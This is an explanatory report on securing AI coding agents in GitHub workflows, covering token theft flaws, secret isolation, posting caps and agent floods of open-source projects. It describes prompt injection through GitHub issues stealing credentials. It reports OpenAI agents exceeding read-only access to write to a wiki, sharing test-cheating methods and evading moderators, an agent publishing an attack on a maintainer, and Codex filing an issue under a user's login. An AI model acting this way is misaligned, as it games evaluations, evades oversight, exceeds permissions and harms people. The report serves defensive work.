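Codex had a flaw that let an attacker steal a token without manipulating the model. When a user starts a task, they choose a branch, a named line of work within the project, and Codex prepares a container and copies the repository into it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) explains that during this setup, Codex placed the branch's name directly into a shell command, so an attacker could add commands by writing them into the name.

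This is ordinary command injection. The remedy, as with SQL injection, is to pass the outside text purely as data, which Codex failed to do. Making the model better at resisting planted instructions would not have helped.

Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, found a flaw that let its researchers extract the GitHub token Codex uses to open a user's repositories. They could then send the token out through the task's output or a network request. According to *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (2026), the attacker needed write access to the repository, which makes the flaw much harder for a stranger to exploit than an open issue form. But each token belonged to the person who had started the task, so a malicious contributor to a shared project could gain access to a colleague's other repositories.

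The token expired quickly, but SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the researchers automated the attack, and that an attacker could in principle steal and use a token before it expired. An attacker could also hide the added commands from a user looking at the branch name.

According to hasamba in *AI Security*, OpenAI received the report on 16 December 2025 and made its first fix on 23 December. It made further fixes in January 2026, including one that reduced the token's access to GitHub. OpenAI had fixed the reported problems by the time BeyondTrust published its findings on 30 March.

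### Attacks on the vendors' own repositories

Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security stole secrets from the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose agents were running with their default configurations. Meged's findings, presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, make careless configuration a less convincing explanation for attacks like the one on Cline. Many customers who copied the same settings as these companies were probably exposed too.

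Witts describes the common weakness as a failure in handing over trust, roughly meaning that one part of the system relies on another part's decision that something is safe. In the attack on Claude Code, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, text in a GitHub issue led to the attacker's code running on the machine, where it could read any file and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Such code can send a token out over any connection the machine allows. The researchers also showed that assumptions about Gemini CLI's restricted shell were wrong, and warned that an attacker could gain lasting control of an agent by changing workflow files the agent could write to.

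Keeping credentials on a different machine or in a separate container would probably have prevented the theft from Claude Code, even with the attacker's code running beside the agent. Anthropic issued several patches during disclosure and eventually assigned the flaw a CVE, which it had not done after Comment and Control.

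## Keeping tokens out of the agent's reach

In an ordinary Actions job, the triage agent can search its own runner for the model key and the read token. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows to give agents what it calls "zero access to secrets". Such an agent can still be manipulated, but it has no token to paste into a comment.

### Separate containers for the agent and the tokens

The runner is still one virtual machine, but the tool divides it into containers and keeps the secrets in ones the agent can't look into. For the triage agent, the move would change the following:

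| Secret | In an ordinary Actions job | In GitHub Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | On the runner, where the agent can read it | In the API proxy, a container that passes requests to the model's provider |
| Read token | On the runner, where the agent can read it | Behind the MCP gateway, a container that manages the agent's other tools |
| Job token with permission to comment | On the runner, where the agent can use it directly | In a separate job that starts after the agent has finished |

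The agent also needs compilers, interpreters and scripts, which are already installed on the runner. GitHub therefore mounts the runner's file system as read-only inside the agent's container and covers selected folders with empty layers, so a program that looks for login keys in those folders finds nothing.

GitHub's architecture page describes a slightly different arrangement, in which the agent sees only some system folders but can read and write the home folder. Many programs store login details there, so the agent may be able to read a credential left by an earlier step.

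### How a model request and a repository read travel

Suppose a stranger reports a crash. The harness puts the report and the owner's instructions into a request for the model. The harness has no API key, so its settings direct the request to the API proxy, which adds the key and forwards the request to the provider. The provider checks the key, bills the owner and returns the model's answer through the proxy. The proxy also logs details of the exchange, so the owner can later see what the agent requested.

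The model's answer might be a request to search for earlier reports of the same crash. That search takes a longer route:

1. The agent sends the request to the MCP gateway. The firewall lets it through because the gateway's address is on the allowlist.
2. The gateway passes the request to the GitHub MCP server, which runs in its own container and offers only the operations that the owner has enabled. Searching might be enabled and deleting a repository disabled.
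3. The server uses the read token to fetch the results from GitHub.
4. The gateway removes anything below the minimum trust level and gives the rest to the agent.

Docker uses a similar design for agents on a developer's own computer. The agent sees only a placeholder for the key, and a proxy outside its sandbox writes the real key into each request. If the agent pasted all its settings into a public comment, the comment would contain the placeholder instead of the key.

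### Using a token without being able to copy it

An agent behind a proxy can't copy the model key, but it can still send requests that the owner pays for. GitHub warns that the proxy is not a "separate caller-authentication boundary" for code already running in the agent's container, so a program that an attacker gets the agent to run can also send requests through the proxy.

ZenML's *Credential Proxy*, a guide to building agents with the company's software, describes the same limit. In the guide's setup, the agent's container gets a separate token for each run, and the token gives access only to the proxy. It can't be used to contact the protected service directly, but anyone who controls the container can use the service through the proxy.

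The proxy still reduces the damage considerably. A copied key works from any computer until the owner revokes it, whereas an attacker who controls a proxied agent loses access when the run ends. But Isbarov and colleagues ran up the owner's model bill without needing to copy a key, so a proxy alone wouldn't stop their attack. A spending cap for each run would limit the cost.

The read token has the same weakness. Behind the gateway, the triage agent can't publish the token, but it can still request files from any repository the token can access and quote them in its answer. The owner has to prevent that by restricting which repositories the token can access.

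The isolation also depends on the operating system's kernel and the software that runs the containers. GitHub trusts both, and acknowledges that its higher-level guarantees may not hold if they fail.

Configuration mistakes are probably a more common danger. GitHub's *Authentication* warns that the agent may be able to see a secret attached at the top level of the workflow file. An owner can also bypass the design by starting an agent directly in an Actions step. GitHub explains how to do this with Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, but warns that the agent gets broad access to the workflow's environment. It recommends Agentic Workflows for most automation.

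### What an agent loses without secrets

GitHub says that agents without secrets "require a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Coding agents need broad access to development tools and the state of the repository, and many break in a simple container because they are designed to use the whole machine. GitHub therefore let the agent see the runner's files, with some folders hidden. Installing everything again inside the container would have duplicated setup work and required more network destinations on the allowlist. The agent can now use the installed version of Python from its normal location, but it also sees more of the machine than it would in a sealed container.

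Some tasks need a password in the same place as the code. For example, a project's tests might log in to a practice database. An agent without the password can't run those tests, so it can't check that part of its work. The owner could put the database behind a gateway, but somebody would have to build and maintain the connection.

Those tests can also run in a conventional workflow after the agent opens a pull request. But actions taken with the job token generally don't start other workflows, so the tests wouldn't start automatically. According to GitHub, starting tests on an agent's pull requests requires an additional credential. That credential can stay outside the agent's container, but the owner has one more secret to protect.

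GitHub describes these drawbacks but doesn't measure them. They are probably small for a triage agent, which mostly reads and comments, and larger for an agent that has to test its changes against private services.

### How scope and lifetime multiply

A token's scope and lifetime determine how much a thief can do with it. A token that opens *r* repositories for *t* hours provides *r* × *t* repository-hours of access. A personal token that opens 40 repositories for 90 days provides 40 × 90 × 24 = 86,400 repository-hours, while a job token that opens one repository for an hour provides one repository-hour.

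The table shows how narrowing each part changes the total. An App token is a temporary token for a GitHub App, an identity that software can use instead of a person's account.

| Token | Repositories | Lifetime | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal token | 40 | 90 days | 86,400 |
| Personal token with a narrower scope | 2 | 90 days | 4,320 |
| App token with the original scope | 40 | 1 hour | 40 |
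| App token with a narrower scope | 2 | 1 hour | 2 |
| Job token | 1 | 1 hour | 1 |

In this example, narrowing the scope divides the total by 20, shortening the lifetime divides it by 2,160, and doing both divides it by 43,200.

A short token lifetime often protects less than the comparison suggests, because the first few minutes are the most useful to a thief. A thief can easily copy two repositories in an hour, particularly by automating the attack, as the researchers did with the Codex branch-name flaw. A short lifetime helps more when the thief is slow or finds the token late, as in the Cline case.

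The calculation also doesn't account for what the token permits or what the repositories contain. A read-only token can't be used to publish a malicious release, however many repositories it can access. A single private repository with customers' data may matter more than 39 public ones.

GitHub's documentation offers an App token as an alternative to a personal token for reading the triage developer's other repositories. A tool creates the token when the workflow starts, limits it to the repositories the owner has named, and revokes it at the end even if the workflow fails. The owner could name the repositories with related code and leave out those with clients' work. But the App's private key is still stored in the project's secrets, and anyone who stole it could create new tokens.

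### GitHub's move away from personal tokens

Until June 2026, an owner who ran Copilot in an agentic workflow had to store a personal access token to pay for the model. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced on 11 June that the built-in job token could be used instead. GitHub (2026) extended the change to Copilot CLI in Actions on 2 July. The owner no longer has to create, store and replace a long-lived secret.

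With the job token, GitHub bills the organisation that owns the repository, so budgets set for individual users no longer apply. Unless the organisation sets its own budget or caps each run, the change that protects the token could also make it easier for a manipulated agent to run up a large bill.

GitHub's documentation still suggests a personal token instead of the job token for repositories that belong to a person, as the triage developer's do, and where central billing isn't available. This can be one of the newer fine-grained tokens, with permission to make Copilot requests. The tool doesn't accept the broader tokens from a user's ordinary login, because the owner can't restrict them appropriately for automation.

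Owners who use other models can avoid stored keys too. Since June 2026, a workflow has been able to prove its identity to Anthropic and receive a short-lived token. Similar methods exist for Gemini through Google Cloud and for Codex through Microsoft's Azure. They take more work to set up than pasting in a key, which may deter owners of small projects.

An old personal token can also stay in use unnoticed. If a token named `GH_AW_GITHUB_TOKEN` is stored, the tool uses it instead of the job token for operations on GitHub. An owner who no longer needs the stored token should delete it.

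The job token could originally read and write almost everything in its repository, according to Houwing (2026) in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*. GitHub made it read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. Owners of older projects had to choose the safer setting themselves, and some probably never did.

### The default block on pull_request_target

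Some triggers give a workflow access to secrets even when a stranger starts it. The best known is `pull_request_target`, which GitHub added in 2020. The usual restrictions on workflows started from forks had prevented maintainers from using them to label or comment on outside contributions automatically. The new trigger solved that by running the project's own workflow with access to its secrets and a token that can write. If that workflow then runs code from the fork, the code can steal the secrets.

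In February 2026, attackers used a misconfigured workflow with this trigger to steal a powerful token from Trivy, a widely used security scanner (Trent 2026, *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*). In March they replaced most published versions of two Trivy components with malicious code, which then ran in other projects' workflows.

GitHub announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that Actions would block the `pull_request_target` trigger in all public repositories, but not private ones, from 2 December 2026 unless a project's policy explicitly allowed it. GitHub had already postponed the change from 2 November. It also scheduled two-hour trials on 9 and 16 November, during which affected workflows would fail with an error message.

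As of 5 December, it is unconfirmed whether enforcement began on schedule. Owners can check their repositories for blocked runs, and shouldn't rely on the new default until they find one.

The block should protect many projects whose owners copied a workflow without understanding the trigger. It offers less protection to projects that want an agent to review outsiders' pull requests, because their owners have a reason to allow the trigger again. Those owners can at least allow it for one workflow file and keep it blocked for the rest.

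Blocking that one trigger leaves others open and doesn't protect the triage agent, which starts when somebody opens an issue. Cline's triage agent didn't need the trigger either, and in most of the exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed, the attack route began with an issue. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) quotes two security developers at the Python Software Foundation, who warn that "a handful" of triggers let strangers start workflows that may have access to secrets.

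### Scanning and redacting what the agent produces

If a secret does reach the agent, software can still look for it before or after publication. Secret scanning searches material already in a repository, which was too late in the Together AI case. Push protection acts earlier, before GitHub accepts a change.

Both usually detect a secret by its form, such as a known prefix followed by a certain number of characters, so they can catch a token that wasn't listed in advance. But they can miss a password with no distinctive form, a token from a service they don't cover, or a secret that a program altered before writing it out.

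Even familiar token formats change. In October, GitHub finished introducing a new format for App tokens that lengthened them from 40 characters to about 520 (GitHub, 2026). The prefix stayed the same, so a scanner that looks only for the prefix would still work, but one that expects exactly 40 characters might miss the new tokens.

GitHub Agentic Workflows also redacts secrets by their exact values. The tool finds the secrets that the workflow refers to, searches the agent's logs and output files for those values, and replaces all but the first three characters with asterisks. It does this before saving the files, even if an earlier step has failed. Exact matching works on a password with no recognisable form and should cause few false alarms. But the tool must have the value in advance, so it would miss a database password that the agent found in the project's own files.

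Exact matching also fails if a program prints the secret in another form. According to Houwing, GitHub's Security Lab pointed out this weakness in 2021. The malware in the Trivy attack searched the runner's memory for the secrets that GitHub hides in logs.

After the agent finishes, GitHub Agentic Workflows also runs a second agent in a separate job to check the proposed comments and code changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. The workflow stops if this agent finds any. The second agent might recognise an unfamiliar password from the surrounding words, which pattern matching can't do. But by default it uses the same model as the first agent and reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so the same attack could mislead both. An owner can add a conventional scanner to this step.

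These checks are worth having because they take little effort and catch honest mistakes, but they are much weaker against an attacker who expects them. Many of the working credentials in Arghire's account appeared on GitHub after push protection became the default, so secrets also leak without an attacker, either because the checks miss them or because the checks are never run on them.

### Revoking an exposed token

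Once a token is public, the owner has to revoke it, which means telling the service that issued it to stop accepting it. Owners under pressure often miss one. Trivy's maintainers replaced only some of their credentials after the first theft, and the attackers kept using the rest. Cline's maintainers deleted the wrong npm token.

Ultralytics, whose image-analysis software is very popular, had a similar problem in December 2024. According to Houwing, attackers got into the project's build process and published four releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. The project's own workflow built the first two, and the attackers uploaded the other two directly, using a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

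Temporary tokens make such mistakes less likely because they expire on their own. For agents that run outside Actions, GitHub (2026) introduced a preview in October that lets an organisation pay for Copilot requests through an App's temporary token. If something goes wrong, the organisation can suspend the App, which ends its access without affecting anyone's personal account.

An owner can also prepare by listing the long-lived secrets that each workflow uses and where to revoke them. If the triage developer adopted the App token and kept a stored model key, the list would contain only the model key and the App's private key.

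## How agents flood projects with comments, issues and pull requests

Even a narrow, short-lived token lets the triage agent comment on every open issue in its repository, which was GitHub's third worry. Comments without secrets or false claims can still do harm, because reading them takes somebody's time.

### When many posts become a flood

Agents flood a project when they post more comments, issues or pull requests than its maintainers can usefully read. Maintainers fall behind when the number of posts per week, multiplied by the hours each takes to assess, exceeds the hours they have. A volunteer with four free hours can get through twenty reviews at ten minutes each, and will probably be glad of them if most point to a real bug. Two reviews that only restate the code take less time, but the volunteer learns nothing from them, and a few dozen like them would make the useful ones hard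 to find.

The TypeScript library Effect is a good test of this definition because agents posted so much and the maintainers were mostly pleased. Over three days in September 2026, the project received 206 pull requests written by agents. Kit Langton, a developer at another company, had set OpenAI's Astra model to look for bugs in the library, and the maintainers encouraged him to continue. Arnaldi reports in *Astra vs. The Boys* that the maintainers merged 195 of the 207 pull requests Langton opened over two weeks. They used their own agents to investigate and revise the proposals.

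At first, the maintainers wanted the pull requests and could process them, so this didn't meet the definition of a flood, but it came close. On the second day, the pull requests used up the project's quota of GitHub runners, and a sponsor had to supply more. On the third day, Tim Smart, who merged 193 of the pull requests, asked Langton to stop because the fixes had begun to cover obscure cases in the project's internal tools. Smart said the findings were good but he had needed to fix up every pull request.

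Smart could stop the flow with one message because Langton was in the same chat channel. Maintainers often can't do that with an outside agent, whose operator may be anonymous, so their main defence is to restrict who can post. If the project's own agent is the cause, the owner can fix its trigger or instructions, or switch it off.

### Failed checks and overlapping sessions

Bob is an autonomous agent that works on the open-source project gptme and writes a blog. On 17 March 2026, it posted 45 comments on two pull requests, all asking an AI review service called Greptile to look at the code. *How I Debugged My Own Spam* (Bob, 2026) traces these comments and several later batches to six faults.

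The first was in a script that ran every 30 minutes. Before posting a request, the script checked GitHub for an earlier one. GitHub limits how many queries an account can make, and when it rejected this query, the script recorded zero earlier requests and posted another. Bob changed the script to record 99 when the check fails, which now prevents the comment.

This fault can't account for all 45 comments. A script that runs every 30 minutes can post about eight comments in four hours, but one pull request received 34 in that time, and the other received 11 in 19 minutes. Bob later found overlapping sessions and a second script that bypassed the shared checks, and both probably contributed.

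Overlapping sessions caused the next eight comments, on another pull request. Two of Bob's sessions looked for an earlier request, found none and posted, because a new comment takes a moment to appear in GitHub's responses. Bob added a lock so that only one session could post at a time. *Three Race Conditions and an Elegant Insight* (Bob, 2026) explains that the lock didn't yet cover the whole check, so several sessions could still find no earlier request before any of them posted, and three more comments followed.

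Erik, who oversees Bob's work, then pointed out that Greptile reviews new pull requests automatically. Most of the comments were unnecessary, even when the checks worked. A filter on incoming text would not have helped, because the faults were in ordinary scripts and no outsider had manipulated the model.

### Runs that start more runs

Bob's last fault was a loop that repeated review requests. Greptile acknowledged a request on one pull request but never delivered a review. After 20 minutes, the script treated the acknowledgement as out of date and posted another request. It posted seven requests this way.

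A tighter loop forms when an agent answers its own comments. Suppose the triage agent's owner makes every new comment start a run so that the agent can handle follow-up questions. The agent's reply is also a new comment, so it starts another run, in which the agent reads the reply and answers it. GitHub's rule against job tokens starting further runs would prevent this, unless the agent posts with a personal token. With a personal token, the thread would grow by a comment every few minutes until somebody noticed or the model budget ran out.

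The growth is much faster if each run starts several others. For example, the agent might split a complicated report into three smaller issues, each of which starts a run that does the same. If each run starts *b* more, generation *g* contains *b*^*g* runs, counting the original run as generation 0.

| Generation | Each run starts 1 more | Each run starts 2 more | Each run starts 3 more |
|---|---|---|---|
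| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 243 |
| Total | 6 | 63 | 364 |

Most of GitHub's sample triage runs took about three minutes. At that length, all 364 runs would finish within 18 minutes if enough runners were available.

If *b* averages less than one, the chain dies out. At an average of 0.5, one run leads to an average of two runs, counting itself, and the owner may never notice. A small change to the instructions could push the average above one and turn an occasional duplicate into a flood.

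### Open-ended goals and borrowed names

An agent can also post too much because its operator never said when to stop. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, built with OpenClaw, was proposing changes to scientific software. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces an account by the agent's anonymous operator. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator also had it schedule its own work, including finding new repositories and responding to issues. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

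These instructions don't specify how many pull requests to open or how to tell whether a project wants them, so an agent could follow them perfectly and still be a nuisance.

Even a goal that concerns a single bug can be vague. In *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, nibzard describes leaving Codex to work overnight on a firmware fault. The agent couldn't find the cause, so it used nibzard's GitHub login to file an issue in a repository belonging to Wokwi, the maker of the emulator it was using. nibzard learned of the issue only afterwards. The report was well organised, with logs and a working example for comparison, and Wokwi's maintainer took it in good humour.

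Agents can flood a popular project even if each one posts only a single decent bug report, because the project receives posts from all of them. Each operator sees only what their own agent posted.

Agents are also hard to count when they post under their owner's name. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined 786 merged pull requests at a financial technology startup. Of these, 229 carried an explicit agent marker and another 428 came from the lead's account without one. Session records covered 342 of the unmarked ones and showed that an agent had opened 330. If agents opened a similar share of the other 86, counting only marked pull requests would have found just over a third of those that agents opened.

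### Bounties and other rewards

The software company Archestra offered $900 to anyone who added a particular feature to its open-source platform. Iskhakov (2026), in *Let's talk about AI slop*, reports that the GitHub issue for the feature eventually had 253 comments. Some came from real contributors with plans and questions, but AI accounts posted pointless "implementation plans" and abused the maintainers. Each comment notified every team member watching the repository, so the useful ones were easy to miss. A request to support xAI's models attracted 27 pull requests, most of them untested. One employee had to spend half a day every week cleaning up.

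A bounty makes sense for a project when each attempt takes a developer days of work, because only people with a fair chance of success will try. Agents remove that restraint. If an attempt costs $5 in model fees, a $900 bounty makes it worthwhile at any chance of success above 1 in 180. This holds however many failed attempts the maintainers have to read, because the operator doesn't bear that burden.

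The file-transfer tool curl had the same problem with its programme that paid people to report security flaws. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, so the maintainers had to read three to five times as many reports to find each real flaw. They ended the programme in January 2026 after six years. A month later, curl began accepting reports through the bounty platform HackerOne again, but without paying for them, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*.

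Ending payments removes only one incentive to flood projects with submissions. Developers quoted by Afroz and colleagues say some people collect GitHub contributions to improve their CVs in a difficult job market. One developer warns that others build convincing profiles to use in later software supply chain attacks.

### The edits to a German wiki

Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a mostly dormant German wiki about programming, in about two months, or roughly 250 a day. By number of edits, this is the largest recorded flood of an outside public site other than a code host. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents belonged to OpenAI and used the pages to share ways of cheating on the company's tests.

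According to Business Today (2026), the agents reportedly had read-only access to the internet but found a flaw in the wiki that let them write to it. The wiki's moderator first noticed the spam on 2 June. When moderators began deleting pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI appeared on the wiki. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had shut the agents down.

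OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. In a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company called the incident misalignment "similar to the ones we'd shared". Fortune (2026) later reported that researchers had found activity by OpenAI agents on 12 more websites.

The agents were writing to one another, but the wiki's moderators still had to clean up. According to the evaluation group METR (2026), a different group of OpenAI agents, which attacked Hugging Face in July, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. That board was on OpenAI's own file-sharing service, so no outside volunteers had to delete them.

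### The burden on maintainers

Security reports are especially time-consuming because maintainers can't safely ignore them. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular project used to receive two or three a week, and that some projects now get hundreds at once. If each report takes two to eight hours, the old rate meant 4 to 24 hours of work a week. A batch of 100 would take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty weeks of full-time work. Many submitters can't answer questions about their reports, so the maintainer has to work out whether the flaw exists.

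Axios says the flood mainly affects the most popular projects, but Geerling (2026), in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, reports a rise in poor AI-written pull requests across more than 300 projects, many of them niche.

Agents can also publicly attack maintainers who reject their work. Matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month, requires any new code to involve a person who understands it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), says the project adopted this policy because of a surge in low-quality contributions. In February, he closed a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun that proposed a small speed improvement. The agent then published a blog post attacking him, and apologised the next day.

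The agent had picked an issue that the project was saving for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that writing up the issue had taken longer than making the change would have. The maintainers put in that effort to teach new contributors, and an agent that takes the task wastes it. They later decided that the improvement was too fragile to merge anyway. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent.

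The agent may not have acted alone. The operator says they neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, but they were anonymous and left the agent running for six more days. In the post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

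Wider data suggest the burden is very uneven. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 popular projects and estimated how many pull requests they would have received each week in 2025 if earlier trends had continued. The actual number was 6.8% higher, or about 520 extra a week, which averages fewer than two per project. Some projects had much larger increases. At Kibana, a data-display tool, the weekly average rose from 364 to 545.

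People who contributed to a project only once accounted for about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests, but projects merged their work 18% less often than the earlier trend predicted. The study can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in 2025, and it ends before agents' pull requests grew rapidly in 2026.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests from 2026 that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop" or similar. It found 1,786, in only 76 repositories. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to a peak of 342 in May, then stayed almost level through July. Many projects probably close such pull requests without labelling them, so the true total is higher.

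Two projects received 42% of the flagged pull requests. One of them, the Python package click, had 291 from 256 different accounts, so limiting each account to one would have stopped only 35. Across the whole set, 14% of the pull requests disclosed at the start that AI had been used. Maintainers flagged 76 as duplicates of other open pull requests and 117 because they looked AI-generated, and gave no reason for 439. Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six hours. Maintainers merged only 11, but this is weak evidence about agents in general, because the study selected pull requests that maintainers had already flagged.

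### How projects receive agents' work

Studies disagree on whether projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, as *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out. One reason is that acceptance rates vary by agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found average rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. Projects accepted documentation changes more often than most other kinds, at a rate of 92% for Codex.

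Results also depend on which projects are studied. In the five repositories examined by *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), maintainers merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Almost all the agents' pull requests came from one agent, Devin. The gap arose before approval, since pull requests that another person had approved were merged at the same rate whether an agent or a person wrote them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that outcomes vary more between repositories for agents than for people. Most repositories in one of its comparisons had received work from only one agent, so Codex's high rate may partly reflect where developers use it.

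A merge also doesn't prove that anyone read the code. The same study found that 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes without a recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, although a maintainer can read a change without commenting. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that when agents' pull requests were rejected, the most common pattern was little or no human response before they closed.

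Agents' pull requests also compete with one another for attention. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's in the same project.

Reviewers seem willing to accept agents' work if somebody takes responsibility for it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that AI authorship alone was not a reason for rejection. Respondents wanted a limited change, an explanation that fitted the project, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when these are missing. The survey measured stated preferences, and maintainers with many pull requests waiting may be less patient in practice.

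Agents also write reviews, and developers find many of them useful. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex. Developers marked about 71% of them as resolved and left 15,652 unresolved. The 71% is an upper estimate of how many were useful, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. Only 1,056 of the unresolved comments received a reply. The most common reasons developers gave for leaving comments unresolved were that the suggestion was wrong or that the agent had mistaken a deliberate design choice for a fault. Comments that included a specific code change were resolved most often, while long and complex ones were resolved less often.

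*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 56.5% of the code changes suggested by human reviewers and 16.6% of those suggested by agents. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that 68% of pull requests reviewed only by people were merged, compared with 45% of those reviewed only by agents. The gap in merge rates may arise partly because people choose to review the more promising pull requests.

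The kind of automated search that floods maintainers with security reports also produces some of the most valuable contributions. This year, an agent built by the security company Aisle found three flaws in OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption. Axios also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries during early testing. A project that refused all agent reports would have to find such flaws another way.

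## Limiting what the agent posts

Staged writes let an agent request a post but not make it, so a project can prevent comment spam and still get the agent's useful comments. GitHub Agentic Workflows calls its version safe outputs. GitHub's "staged mode" is a different feature that previews posts without publishing them.

### How a staged write works

Suppose the triage developer has moved the agent to GitHub Agentic Workflows and a stranger reports a crash. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the reference page for the feature, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describe what happens next:

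1. Before any run, the owner has listed the operations the agent may request. The triage agent's list might contain only comments. The software blocks everything else.
2. The agent investigates the crash with permission to read but not to write. To answer the reporter, it calls a tool and supplies the text of the comment.
3. A server in a separate container checks that the request has the right form and adds it to a file. The agent gets back an identifier, which confirms that the server recorded the request, not that the comment exists.
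4. The agent's job ends, and Actions stores the file.
5. A second job, which has permission to write, downloads the file. It checks the number of requests, cleans the text and confirms that the agent may post in that repository. Then it posts the comment.

The scan for secrets and malicious code runs between the two jobs. A request that fails any of these checks never reaches GitHub's servers.

An attacker who takes over the agent can still make requests but never gets a token with write access. The second job is ordinary software that counts the requests and compares the count with a limit, so wording a request more persuasively doesn't raise the limit.

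Depending on the owner's settings, the second job can carry out a staged write, such as publishing a comment or even merging a pull request, before anyone has looked at it.

If the second job fails, for example because of a temporary fault, someone with admin or maintain access to the repository can also use the stored file to replay the requests. Replay works even on requests that the scan blocked, so whoever uses it should read the requests first.

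### Default caps

Each type of operation has a per-run cap, which the owner can change. These are some of the current defaults:

| Operation | Default cap per run |
|---|---|
| Comment on an issue, pull request or discussion | 1 |
| Open an issue | 1 |
| Open a pull request | 1 |
| Close an issue | 1 |
| Close a pull request without merging it | 10 |
| Comment on a line of code in a review | 10 |
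| Hide a comment | 5 |
| Add labels | 5 requests, with up to 10 labels each |
| Report a code-scanning alert | No limit |

GitHub's third worry was that an agent might comment on every open issue. Two defaults prevent this within a single run. The agent can post only one comment, and that comment goes to the issue that started the run. The second job takes the issue's number from the event and ignores any other number the agent supplies. An owner can let the agent choose the issue, which some tasks need, but then the limit on the number of comments is the only protection.

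The agent also can't post in other repositories unless the owner allows it. With these defaults, nibzard's agent could not have used a staged write to file its overnight bug report with Wokwi.

If an agent exceeds a cap, the second job rejects the whole batch. For example, if the owner allows three comments and the agent requests four, the job rejects all four and lists them in an error message. GitHub's reason is that carrying out only part of a plan could leave the project in an inconsistent state. That makes sense for linked issues, but less so for unrelated comments, where going one over the limit means losing three useful answers.

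Each type of post is counted separately, so an owner who enables comments, issues, pull requests and review comments with the default caps allows up to 13 posts per run.

The caps also don't cover posts by GitHub's own software, which by default adds a status comment when a run starts and edits it when the run ends. The software also reports failed runs as issues, so an agent that often crashes can create noise without posting anything itself. Owners can turn these reports off or limit them to certain kinds of failure.

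### What content cleaning removes

One comment can still do damage, for example by linking to a fake login page or notifying people who have nothing to do with the project. The second job therefore changes the text before posting it:

| What the agent wrote | What the software does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Control characters and invisible zero-width characters | Removes them | Text that looks different to people and programs |
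| A link to an unlisted domain | Replaces it with "(redacted)" | Links to harmful sites |
| A command such as "/close" at the start | Puts a backslash in front | Another bot carrying out the command |
| A mention of someone outside the project and the discussion | Puts it in code formatting | Notifications to strangers |
| An HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display | Removes it | Hidden instructions for the next agent |
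| Very long text | Cuts it | Comments too large to read or store |

Links to GitHub's own domains are always permitted, and the owner can add other domains. According to the reference page, only https links are kept, but the specification also permits http links and email addresses, so an owner who cares about the difference should test which are kept.

The software restricts mentions of bots less than mentions of people. A comment that mentions @copilot might start another agent, but by default the software disables such mentions only after the first ten. A single mention could be enough, so an owner who doesn't need these mentions should set the limit to zero.

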